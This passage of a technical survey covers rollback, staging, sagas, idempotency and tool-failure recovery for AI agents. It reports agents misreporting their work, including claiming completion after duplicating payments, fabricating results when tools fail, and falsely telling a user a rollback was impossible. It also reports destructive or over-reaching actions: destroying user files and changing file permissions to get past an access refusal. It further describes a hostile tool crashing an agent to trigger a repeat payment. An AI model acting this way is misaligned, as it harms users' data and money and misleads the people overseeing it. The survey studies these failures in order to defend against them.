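| The script deletes `notes.txt` | Staged file 1 | Nothing | The deletion, then snapshot 2 |
| The agent returns to snapshot 1 | Staged file 1 | The real file | The return to snapshot 1 |

When the agent opens `main.c` for writing, YoloFS copies it into the staging folder and applies the edit to the copy. When the agent deletes `notes.txt`, YoloFS changes only the map, so the agent no longer sees the file even though it is still on the disk.

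YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command by default. Each snapshot is only a marker in the journal, so taking one copies no files. If the agent edits `main.c` again after snapshot 1, YoloFS first makes a new copy for the edit, and the earlier staged file keeps the version from snapshot 1.

After the script finishes, YoloFS lists what the script changed, including the deletion of `notes.txt`. If the agent recognises that the deletion was a mistake, it can return to snapshot 1. YoloFS then rebuilds the map from the journal entries up to that point, and `notes.txt` reappears. The journal also keeps the later entries, so the agent can return to snapshot 2 if going back was a mistake.

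At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes. Committing them replaces the real `main.c` with staged file 1. Aborting discards everything staged and leaves the disk as it was. The agent can't commit or abort. If the agent had missed the deletion, the user could still have rejected it, because it would have appeared in the review.

This design avoids the main performance problems of ordinary layers. Because the map needs only the current state, file operations don't slow down as snapshots accumulate. Renaming a large file changes the map without copying the contents. In a test that edited and rebuilt the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as an ordinary filesystem, apart from the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files.

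YoloFS runs only on Linux. It can't undo the reading of a secret, so it also has the access rules described earlier.

### Did agents notice the damage?

Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter also deleted documentation. In others, a code-checking program deleted source files, and a packaging command deleted the source code it had just packaged. The harmful step was in a readable script in the easiest tasks and in a compiled program in the hardest.

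With YoloFS, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks without being told to look for destructive changes. In the formatter task, it saw the deleted files in the list of changes, went back, and read the script to find the cause. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks. In the other, it examined the program first and asked the user.

The three changes it accepted looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, an installer replaced the user's settings with defaults, and a repair tool rewrote two configuration files. All three changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But the test included no users, so it doesn't show how many would have noticed.

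The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing source folder stands out. A real build may change thousands of files, and one wrong deletion among them is much easier to miss. The tasks do show that an agent can recognise a mistake from its effects when the command itself gave no warning.

Staging didn't interfere with ordinary work, since Claude Code completed about as many of the 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS as without it. Most of the drop in interruptions came from tasks inside the project folder. There, the agent never had to stop for the user with YoloFS, compared with 0.8 times per task without it. Outside the project, it stopped 0.9 times per task with YoloFS and 1.1 times without. These counts include only interruptions that made the agent wait, so they leave out the time a user would spend on the final review.

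### Why program memory matters

Restoring files doesn't change what running programs have already read from them. Suppose an agent starts a web server, edits its settings file and has the server load the new settings. If the harness then restores the file, the server keeps running with the new settings. Restoring only the program causes the opposite problem, because its memory then refers to files that have since changed. The harness therefore has to restore both the files and the program to the same point in time.

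Unsaved text in a browser may exist only in memory. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tab and tried to recover the text with the browser's command for reopening closed tabs. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in an ordinary text box, but Safari returned the box empty. A text editor with formatting came back empty in all three browsers. Drafts returned in full in all three if the page saved every change to the browser's local storage. They tested Safari by a different method, so its different result may not be due to the browser alone. An agent that closes a tab can permanently lose a user's draft, depending on the page.

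A virtual-machine snapshot can capture memory and files together, but it is slow because it covers the whole simulated computer. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that one step by a coding agent changes, on average, about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes.

For files, DeltaBox adapts OverlayFS so that layers can change while programs are running. A checkpoint freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top, and a restore switches back to the earlier set of layers. For memory, DeltaBox uses an operating-system feature called a fork, which duplicates a running program without immediately copying its memory. The two copies share memory until one writes to it, and then the system copies only the affected part. DeltaBox freezes one copy as the checkpoint and lets the other continue. To restore, it forks the frozen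 copy and discards the program that went wrong.

DeltaBox takes each checkpoint between actions, when no command is halfway through changing a file, so the saved memory and files match. It does most of this work while the agent waits for the language model's next response. Frozen copies gradually fill memory, so DeltaBox also saves each checkpoint to disk and can drop older copies from memory. Restoring from disk takes about 9 milliseconds.

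| System | Average checkpoint | Average restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| E2B | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |

Dong and colleagues ran all three systems themselves on recorded coding tasks. E2B and CubeSandbox save a whole virtual machine, while DeltaBox works inside one and saves only the agent's program and the project it is working on. Some of DeltaBox's speed therefore comes from saving less. If the agent writes a file elsewhere in the virtual machine, a DeltaBox rollback does not remove it.

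Speed matters most for agents that try many approaches and keep backtracking. On such tasks, saving and restoring took 41.5% of total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, compared with 1–2% with DeltaBox. A person who wants a restore point before one risky command can easily wait a second.

Resuming from a snapshot of promising work can also be less successful than starting over. Graviet and Shah compared the two approaches within the same total budget. Fresh attempts succeeded in 17 of 25 runs, and resumed attempts succeeded in 6. The snapshots preserved wrong code along with right code, and the new agents often kept building on the wrong code. They also used much of their budget working out what the previous agent had done. The comparison covered only five tasks and one inexpensive model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and better ways of choosing snapshots could change the result.

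### Undoing a mistake without erasing later work

Every method so far restores an earlier state. If a colleague has changed the same file since then, that state doesn't include their work.

Suppose a file has two paragraphs, "The meeting is on Monday" and "Bring a laptop". An agent wrongly changes "Monday" to "Tuesday", and a colleague later changes "laptop" to "tablet". Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit corrects the day but also undoes the colleague's change. A three-way merge compares that copy, the agent's version and the current file to separate the two changes, so the software can restore "Monday" and keep "tablet". If the colleague had instead changed "Tuesday" to "Tuesday at nine", both edits would affect the same words, and a person would have to decide how to resolve them.

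Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit, each on four test files, and got the same result for all four.

| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
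| On the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

Git has the same problem when an instruction depends on what is latest. An agent commits a mistake, and a colleague then commits a new file on the same branch. The agent, told to undo its commit, runs:

`git reset --soft HEAD~1`

`HEAD~1` means the commit before the latest one. Just after the agent made its commit, this would have pointed to the state before the mistake. But the colleague's commit is now the latest, so the command removes that commit from the branch and leaves the agent's mistake in place. In both of Waghmare and Sufi's test runs, the colleague's file was still on the disk, but the branch no longer included the commit that added it.

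To prevent this, the harness checks before the undo runs whether the latest commit is still the agent's own, and stops if it isn't. The harness can also identify the agent's commit by its unique code and use `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses it. This keeps the colleague's commit, though a person may still need to resolve the conflict if the two changes overlap.

The same reset can fail even when nobody else has touched the project. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, undoing it restored the files but not Git's markers for the unfinished merge. Without those markers, the next commit would not record that the two lines had been joined. This is the exception mentioned earlier to the "restorable" label for `git_commit`.

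In the database tests, such damage could pass a check. An agent created a table in SQLite, a small database program, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, so a test that compared the database before the agent's change and after the undo would pass, even though the added row was lost. A proper test must check that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

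For a changed value, the harness can build the check into the undo itself. If an agent changes a price from 10 to 12, the undo can be "set the price to 10 if it is still 12". If someone has since changed the price to 15, the command leaves it at 15. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this kind of update restored the earlier value when only other rows had changed since the agent's change, and left the value alone when the same row had changed.

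All these tests used small invented files and databases, chosen to expose particular problems, so they don't show how often an undo would erase someone's work in practice. The later edits were also always complete before the undo began. If the guard runs as a separate step and a colleague saves a file between the check and the restoration, the undo could still overwrite their work.

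## How can effects on outside services be undone or held back?

A system can offset an effect on an outside service with a second action, such as a refund, or hold the first action back until it has checked the whole task. Neither is as reliable as restoring a file. A cancellation can fail or carry a fee, and an agent can't hold back an action if it needs the result to continue. The hardest case is a request that times out, because the agent can't tell whether the service carried it out. In tests from 2026, the strongest models often repeated a request that was delayed but hadn't failed. Better models made little difference, so the best general remedy was to change the services.

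### Why a database rollback can't recall a payment

A database can undo a change because it controls everything the change affects. It groups changes into a transaction, hides them from other users until the commit, and discards them all if one fails.

Suppose a shop records a refund of 50 euros in such a transaction and also asks a payment company to send the money. If a later step fails, the shop's database discards its record of the refund. But the payment company has already committed the transfer in its own database, and the shop can't roll that transfer back. The rollback has made things worse, because the shop's records no longer show money that it has sent.

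An email has the same problem, since the recipient's mail server holds its own copy. Vanlightly points out in *Remediation* that nobody can make the wrong person unread an email. The sender can only follow up with a correction.

Separate companies could in principle use two-phase commit, in which each one prepares its change and waits for a shared signal to make it final. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) rejects this method for agents because it takes more coordination and can block participants while the outcome is uncertain. For example, an airline would have to keep a seat locked while a language model compared hotels.

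### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for tasks too long to fit in one database transaction. Each step commits as soon as it finishes. If a step fails, the system runs a compensating step for each earlier step, starting with the most recent.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a trip that needs a flight, a hotel and a car. The agent books the flight and then the hotel, but the car booking fails. A saga cancels the hotel first and then the flight. If the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight, cancelling the flight first could leave the traveller owing the full room rate.

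In a saga, unlike in a database transaction, each step can affect other people before the whole task is finished. While the agent was looking for a car, the hotel may have turned another guest away, and cancelling the booking frees the room without bringing that guest back.

The system has to save what a cancellation will need when it makes the booking. By the time something fails, the harness may have condensed the conversation and dropped the details. Chang and Geng list what their travel example keeps outside the model:

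| Saved at booking | Why recovery needs it |
|---|---|
| Confirmation number | To identify the booking to cancel |
| Cancellation policy and deadline | To know the fee and how long the option lasts |
| Price and running total | To check the refund and see what is left for a replacement |
| Links between bookings | To find the other bookings that a cancellation affects |
| Dates and the traveller's preferences | To book something else |

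The links and preferences matter because recovery often takes more than cancelling. If a flight is delayed, for example, the system may have to change the hotel dates or find another hotel.

Cancellation fees affect the order in which the agent should book. Suppose cancelling the flight costs 60 euros, cancelling the hotel or car is free, and no car is available for one trip in ten. Booking the flight first then leads to an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 euros in cancellation fees per trip, which the agent can avoid by booking the flight last. The last step of a saga never needs compensation for a later failure, so the step that is most expensive to reverse should usually go last. However, the flight may sell out or become more expensive while the agent makes the other bookings.

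A fee can also make cancelling the wrong choice. A traveller with a flight and a hotel might take taxis, but an automatic saga would pay 60 euros to cancel a trip the traveller still wants.

Cancellations can also fail. If the hotel's system is down, the software can try again later, as long as a repeated cancellation has no further effect. If the cancellation times out, the software doesn't know whether the booking still exists. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a timed-out cancellation as a new unknown to resolve, never as a completed rollback. It also forbids cancelling an earlier step while a later one that depends on it may still exist. If the hotel booking depended on the flight, the flight would have to stay booked until the hotel's status was clear.

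### Recovery by a model or from a log

Few agent systems offer any kind of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works, most of them on agents that keep information between sessions, and found it in only 27. Some of those 27 can only correct a stored fact or unwind a half-finished workflow, so fewer still can undo an effect on an outside service. The review isn't exhaustive, but many of its searches targeted rollback and related topics, so the low count probably isn't due to a lack of looking.

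Chang and Geng's SagaLLM uses language models to plan both the task and the recovery. In its travel example, a model proposes itineraries, the user picks one, and the system turns it into a sequence of bookings with matching cancellations. Separate checking agents review prices, dates and dependencies. If a booking fails, the system cancels the bookings it must and has the model replan only the affected part of the trip.

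Replanning is flexible, but models make mistakes when replanning. In one of Chang and Geng's tests, Claude 3.7 planned a family's Thanksgiving dinner and then had to revise the plan because one guest's flight was three hours late. The new plan left the oven unattended, which the instructions forbade, and allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive. SagaLLM therefore stores such constraints outside the main model and gives them to checking agents with very short prompts.

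Vanlightly argues that the agent that made a mistake may be poorly suited to repair it, because the false belief that caused the mistake can also spoil the repair. In one case, Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder and didn't detect that the command had failed. It then moved the user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to put them back, it looked for them in that nonexistent folder. In the Replit case, the agent told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his data.

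RAC takes most of the recovery away from the agent. A program records the agent's tool calls and runs the cancellations from that record. For the trip, it works as follows:

1. **Record.** Before each call runs, RAC logs the tool and its arguments as pending. Afterwards it adds the result and marks the call completed or failed.
2. **Retry.** When the car booking fails, RAC uses the error code and a language model to judge whether the problem is temporary. If so, it waits and tries again.
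3. **Try an alternative.** If that doesn't work, RAC asks a model for another tool that could do the job, such as a second rental firm's, and runs it.
4. **Compensate.** If there is still no car, RAC uses the log to work out which calls came later or depended on others, and cancels the hotel and then the flight. It takes the confirmation numbers from the logged responses.
5. **Report.** RAC adds the failure and the cancellations to the agent's prompt, so that the agent doesn't, for example, go on to charge a booking fee.

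For the fourth step, RAC needs to pair `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`, the tool that offsets it. A developer can list such pairs in the settings, or a tool's author can name the compensating tool in its MCP description, using a field that Perera and colleagues propose. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to find the pair and the inputs. Most of the published tests relied on the language model, so they don't show how well recovery works when a person has set the pairs in advance.

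RAC can also miss side effects, because it assumes a call had none if it can't find a compensating tool. Perera and colleagues argue that raising an error for every tool without an undo would block harmless calls, such as printing a line of text. But sending an email has no undo either, and RAC would assume it had no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible, which is safer but causes more interruptions.

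RAC also rolls back every step in the log, including those unrelated to the failure. The published pseudocode stops at the first cancellation that fails and reports the error, so if the hotel can't be cancelled, the flight stays booked until someone intervenes.

### RAC's results

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with an ordinary agent. They couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to run and got no reply from its developers, so they repaired and completed the code themselves. The comparison uses their version, which may perform worse than the original.

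On τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, counting runs in which the agent safely declined the task. In the telecom domain, RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM 2%, though RAC used more tokens per task (176,000 versus 100,000).

Five planning problems, whose descriptions listed what might go wrong, were too easy for success rates to distinguish the systems. The ordinary agent solved all of them in every run. SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens on each, while RAC used 9,000 to 33,000. The paper reports inconsistent results for RAC on one of these problems, with success in three of three runs in one place and one of three in another.

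The researchers then added three problems involving failures that the description didn't mention. The table shows successes out of three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4, a stronger model.

| Problem | Ordinary agent | Same agent, told how to recover | SagaLLM, rebuilt | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down briefly | 0 → 0 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 → 3 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 0 | 3 → 3 |
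| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 |

Only the group booking test required the agent to undo steps that had succeeded. The agent booked flights for three people one at a time, and the test always rejected the third booking, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with the weaker model and in none with the stronger one. Perera and colleagues blame hallucinations by the stronger model, which suggests that RAC's recovery depends partly on the model.

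Three runs are too few to settle this. A system that succeeds half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. RAC also succeeded in only one more run than SagaLLM on this problem. It was faster (74 seconds against 173), but it used about twice as many tokens and made an average of 15 compensating calls, although only two bookings needed cancelling.

The results suggest that using a log takes fewer resources than replanning when something unexpected happens. With its limits removed, SagaLLM responded to the permanent breakdown by replanning ten times, using 5 million tokens and making about 34,000 unnecessary compensating calls before it gave up.

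### Holding effects back

If a system holds an action back, it can cancel the action rather than undo it. The simplest method is a fixed delay, like the 48 hours Railway now waits before deleting a volume. Cordon, a system from Chen and colleagues, instead holds effects until the end of the task and then checks them together.

Their example is an agent that has to find the cause of an outage. It reads a log that happens to contain a secret key, summarises the log, writes a note for the repair team and prepares a Slack message to the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable on its own, but together they could send the key to people who shouldn't have it. Cordon handles the task in four parts:

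- **Local changes.** Cordon stages the note apart from the real files, as YoloFS does.
- **Outbox.** Cordon puts the message in a queue together with its recipient, its permission status and an idempotency key.
- **Derived data.** Cordon records that the summary came from the log and the message came from the summary. The message therefore counts as derived from a secret even if it doesn't contain the key's exact text.
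- **One check before commit.** Cordon examines the file changes, messages, permissions and data sources together. If everything passes, it updates the real files and releases the messages. If not, it discards the changes and cancels the messages.

Tracking derived data could also block a harmless summary, because a summary of a log that contains a secret may not reveal the secret.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, and it stopped all of them before any harm took effect. The existing defences they adapted for the test stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the effect had happened.

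The same team built the workflows, the rules and the adapted defences. The suite also pairs each of nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, so each kind was tested alone and on only five workflows. A product that combined a sandbox, an output filter and approvals might stop many more than 14. The results show that a check on the whole task can catch problems that individual checks miss, but they are weak evidence of how many attacks Cordon would stop in ordinary use.

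Cordon didn't noticeably interfere with harmless work. The agent scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on a subset of τ-bench, and 100% both ways on a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. On the risky workflows, the average task took 31 seconds with Cordon when an approver accepted everything, and 26 seconds without it.

The outbox works best for actions whose results the agent doesn't need, such as a notification or a final payment. It is less useful for the trip, because while a flight booking waits in the outbox, the agent has no seat or confirmation number, and somebody else may take the last seat. The agent has to make that booking immediately and rely on compensation if a later step fails. Cordon covers only tools whose effects it can observe. It blocks other tools or records that their effects are outside its control.

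Some changes, such as repairs to a failing cloud service, only make sense on a live system. STRATUS, a 2025 system for such repairs, follows a rule called transactional no-regression, under which its agents must not leave the service worse than they found it. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, describes the rule as a form of rollback and notes that the evidence for such practices comes mostly from code repositories and test environments.

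How well a rule like this works depends on how it measures "worse". If the measure counts only error messages, a restart that clears the errors but loses a hundred waiting orders would look like an improvement. The rule also can't help with an effect that nobody can reverse, such as an alert sent to every customer by mistake.

### When a request times out

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer 50 euros and gets no answer. There are three possibilities:

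| What happened | What the agent finds if it checks at once | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | No charge | Send it again |
| The service charged the customer, but the reply was lost | One charge | Stop |
| The request is still on its way | No charge | Wait, or repeat it safely |

The first and third cases look the same. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents cope with these faults in 25,930 runs, using six simulated services and nine recent models. The simulation caused the faults by design, so the results show what agents do after a fault but not how often faults occur.

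When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they repeated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and then the first one arrived too.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within time *T* when its first request is lost, which means it must send a second request within that time. If the first request instead takes effect after a delay longer than *T* + λ, where λ is the time a new record takes to become visible, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost. It therefore sends the second request, and the service acts twice.

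An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from causing a second charge. The service stores the key with the result of the first request and returns that result if another request arrives with the same key. It doesn't matter which copy arrives first. In Li's simulation, as with the payment company Stripe, the service rejects a repeated key if the details of the charge have changed.

An agent can also wait before it checks. Li compared the two remedies when the first request was always 90 seconds late and when its delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The table shows how often four models completed the task without duplicating anything, and the average simulated time per run.

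| Remedy | 90-second delay | Variable delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99%, 3.8 min | – |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait an hour, then check | – | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Every service accepts keys | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

Waiting works better than idempotency keys if the delay is short and has a known upper limit. Few services publish one, and when the delay varied, even an hour's wait did worse than keys. Keys fell short of 100% because some agents sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. The harness can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself and reusing it for retries.

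Keys also help when the network delivers a single request twice. The agent sees only a success, so it has no reason to check. This fault led to duplicates in 74% of the strongest models' runs. In a comparison of four models, the rate fell from 74% to 7% when every service accepted keys.

However, an agent can use a key only if the service accepts one. In the ordinary version of Li's simulation, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. Zhu and colleagues add that keys expire. A service that deletes them after a day will treat a later repeat as a new request.

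Without a key, the agent may be able to check the request's status with the service. A reply that the request has finished is conclusive, but a list of recent charges may be out of date. A misleading check can lead to more duplicates than no check. Li found that strong models duplicated 28% to 31% of actions that they could look up but couldn't repeat safely, and only 13% of those that they had no way to look up, for which they usually asked a person.

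The agent's own report isn't a reliable warning either. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

These findings show another weakness in RAC. Its pseudocode retries errors that look temporary without checking whether a timed-out call took effect. If the car firm accepted the first request but its reply was lost, a retry could book a second car. RAC would also have marked the first call as failed, so a rollback based on completed calls could miss the first booking.

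### Repeated effects after a restore

Restoring a saved copy of an agent can also repeat an effect, because it erases the agent's record of the effect without undoing the effect on the outside service. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that sends a payment and then crashes. The harness restores the agent to a point before the payment, so the agent pays again. If the model generates the reference number for each payment, the second number is likely to be different, and the bank treats the request as new.

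A payee could exploit this. In the paper's example, Bob controls one of the agent's tools and makes it crash just after the agent pays him. The paper also collects reports of related bugs in 12 agent frameworks, including calls that run again when a task resumes or after a user approves them.

To prevent this, the harness should create the reference number and keep it in a log that the restore doesn't rewind. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) uses such a log. The system records what it is about to do, sends the request, and then records the outcome. If it crashes after sending the request but before recording the outcome, it marks the request as "unknown" when it restarts and doesn't send it again automatically. If the service can confirm what happened, and the developer has set up a way to ask, the system can resolve the request's status. Otherwise it leaves the request for a person.

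### Choosing the next step

Treating an outcome as unknown prevents a duplicate, but it doesn't finish the task. The agent might be able to check the outcome, wait, repeat the request with its key, continue with unrelated work, cancel something or ask for help. Zhu and colleagues built a system that chooses among these options.

The system keeps a list of every situation consistent with its observations so far. After the billing timeout, the list would include a lost request, a completed charge and a late request. The system allows an action only if it causes no new violation in any of these situations, however unlikely. It would block a second charge without a key because that could charge the customer twice, but it could allow one with a valid key. A planner then compares the allowed actions several steps ahead.

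The safety check seems to matter more than the planner. The planner safely completed 28 of 37 simulated cases, but so did each of three simpler methods that used the same check. The planner spent 188 units in simulated fees, compared with 192 for one of the simpler methods, but it took 9.5 seconds of total computing time, compared with that method's 0.14 seconds.

Two small language models benefited much more from the planner's advice. They completed 30 of 58 attempts with its recommendations and 9 of 58 with only the evidence. The safety check ran in both conditions, blocking 123 unsafe proposals with the advice and 317 without it. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test advice from the simpler methods. Since those methods did as well as the planner on their own, their advice might have helped just as much.

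The researchers also gave the system a complete list of what each service might do, including how later attempts could turn out, which is far more information than a real agent would have. If a list omits the actual outcome, the system may approve an unsafe action.

The system had no safe way to finish some cases. In one, the action had worked, but the service offered no way to confirm it, so the system couldn't tell whether anything had happened. Zhu and colleagues recommend handing such a case to a person, along with the requests already sent, the confirmed effects, what remains uncertain and which next steps are still allowed.

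## What should an agent do when a tool fails?

The right response depends on whether a retry could succeed. Retrying often works if the service was briefly overloaded, but wastes time if it refused the request. The hardest failure to handle is a reply that looks valid but is incomplete or wrong, because the agent sees no error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately broke the tools of four agents. Depending on the model, the agents still got the right result in 19% to 68% of runs and confidently made up a result in 6% to 26%.

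### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | The service is overloaded | Wait, then repeat the same call |
| Permanent refusal | The agent has no right to read the file | Use another permitted source, or report the refusal |
| Changed interface | The service has renamed a field | Fetch the tool's current description and correct the call |
| Valid-looking reply that is partial or wrong | A query returns half the rows and no error | Check the reply, and treat the data as missing if it fails the check |

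Software can often recognise the first three from the error. Web services use the code 429 for too many requests and 503 for an unavailable service, and both problems are usually temporary. The codes 401 and 403 mean the caller lacks permission. Some errors don't fit any row. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classes a missing file as ambiguous, because the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report to the user.

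In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 57,240 GitHub discussions from 1,774 MCP projects. Of the failures they could classify fully, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or invalid content, and 10% were delays or missing replies. They judged 91% to be permanent. But few people report an error that disappears on the second try, so temporary errors are surely more common in practice than this figure suggests.

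### Retries and circuit breakers

Suppose a task needs ten tool calls, and each has a 20% chance of a temporary failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. If the harness makes up to three attempts, a call fails only when all three do, and the chance rises to

(1 − 0.2³)¹⁰ = 0.992¹⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The average call takes 1.24 attempts, so this improvement costs about a quarter more requests.

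Retrying doesn't fix a permanent fault. If half of the failures in the example were permanent, each call would still have a 10% chance of failing no matter how many times the harness retried it, and at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the ten-call tasks could succeed.

The failures may also not be independent. If a service is down for a minute, three attempts within a second will all fail. The harness should lengthen the delay after each attempt, for example to 1, 2 and then 4 seconds, up to some maximum. It should also add a small random delay, so that a thousand agents cut off at the same moment don't all retry at once. It should retry only errors listed as temporary. If the call has side effects, it also needs an idempotency key or another way to rule out a duplicate.

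Retries should happen in one place. If the model, the harness and the service's software library each try three times, one failing call can turn into 27 requests.

A circuit breaker stops an agent from repeatedly calling a service that is down. It works like this:

1. The harness counts consecutive failures for each service, and a success resets the count.
2. At a limit, such as five, the breaker opens. Further calls fail at once, with a message that names the service and the time of the next attempt.
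3. After a waiting period, the breaker lets one trial call through. If that succeeds, normal service resumes. If it fails, the waiting period starts again.

If every request to a dead service takes 30 seconds to time out, ten calls with three attempts each waste 15 minutes. A circuit breaker that stops sending requests after five failures cuts this to two and a half minutes. It should count only faults in the service, because otherwise a model that sends five bad requests could cut off a working tool for everyone.

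*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent framework that includes circuit breakers, retries with random delays and fault injection for testing, so developers don't have to write these themselves.

### Another tool, or less of the task

If retries fail, the harness can offer an equivalent tool. In an extended version of the τ²-bench shop, an agent that can't fetch one order's details can request a list of the customer's orders instead. The list contains only summaries, so the agent has to check that it includes every field the task needs.

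A fallback must not have wider permissions than the tool it replaces. Otherwise the agent can gain access whenever a tool fails, as it did after the credential error at PocketOS. The harness can enforce this by listing what each tool may read, change and send, and to whom. It then accepts a fallback only if everything on the fallback's list is also on the original tool's list.

Benchmarks can reward agents for breaking this rule. In one of Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford's tests, the operating system refused access to a file the agent needed. DeepSeek-V4 produced the right answer in 9.7% of runs, and in 81.9% when the researchers let it change the file's permissions. They counted this as recovery, but on a real computer somebody may have restricted access deliberately.

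Without a suitable fallback, the agent may still be able to do part of the job safely. When a shop's payment service is down, the harness can switch the agent to read-only mode by removing every tool that changes something. The harness should also reject calls to those tools, since their names may still be in the prompt. The agent can then look up orders and prepare a refund, but not issue it.

A partial answer is useful only if the agent states what is missing. If an agent has to add up sales from 12 branches and two requests fail, it should give the sum for the other ten, name the two missing branches, and not call the result the total. The harness detects failed calls, so it can add the list of them to the answer rather than rely on the model to do so.

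The last option is to stop. The harness should mark the task as incomplete in a form that other software can read, and list what the agent finished, what it tried and what failed. But agents can stop too soon. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes a run in which an agent completed two of a customer's three requests, then transferred the customer to a person immediately after one error about a missing field.

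### How well do agents recover?

Chen and colleagues at Amazon added tool failures to existing benchmarks. Each tool call had a 40% chance of failing, with at most five random failures per task. They tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The one exception and several of the smaller drops could be due to chance. The failure rate was deliberately high, so these figures don't measure how much performance falls in ordinary use.

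To help agents recover, the researchers added a "memory" of tool failures to the prompt. It has three parts:

- For each tool and type of error, it estimates how often a task still succeeds after that error. If the estimate starts from one imagined success and one imagined failure, and eight of ten real tasks then succeed, it becomes (1 + 8) / (2 + 10) = 0.75.
- It lists which tools can replace which.
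- It gives fixed rules, such as retrying at least once and confirming every field from actual tool results before an irreversible action.

On 402 retail tasks held back for testing, a small Qwen3 model succeeded 64.3% of the time without tool failures and 20.1% with them. The memory raised the success rate with failures to 36.9%, recovering a little over a third of the drop. Training the model on failures as well raised it to 40.8%.

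The estimates probably matter less than the written advice. In a separate comparison, the rules and the list of replacements alone gained 10.5 points, and the estimates alone gained 1.7. The 16.8-point result also depended on updating the estimates after each task with the benchmark's record of whether the agent had succeeded, which a real shop often wouldn't know until a customer complained. The tests also made retries safer than they are in practice, because a call that returned an error never took effect.

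The memory helped most with visible errors. With it, success rose by 25 points when a server reported an error but fell by 4.6 points when a tool returned slightly wrong values.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found the same weakness in nine larger models with their benchmark ToolMaze. Recovery here means retrying successfully, finding another route, or stopping when no route exists. These averages, partly calculated from the gaps the paper reports, are for agents whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

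| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81% | 38% |
| Valid-looking but wrong reply | 28% | 18% |

The warning made a large difference to some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed. When faults occurred, it completed 22% without the warning and 42% with it.

Larger models don't seem to recover much better from tool failures. When Iannillo and colleagues injected mostly permanent faults into 25 tasks, the average quality score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its score than a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family, although the margin of error doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Zhu and colleagues compared six open models and found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points more recovery.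 Those models came from different developers, so they differed in more than size.

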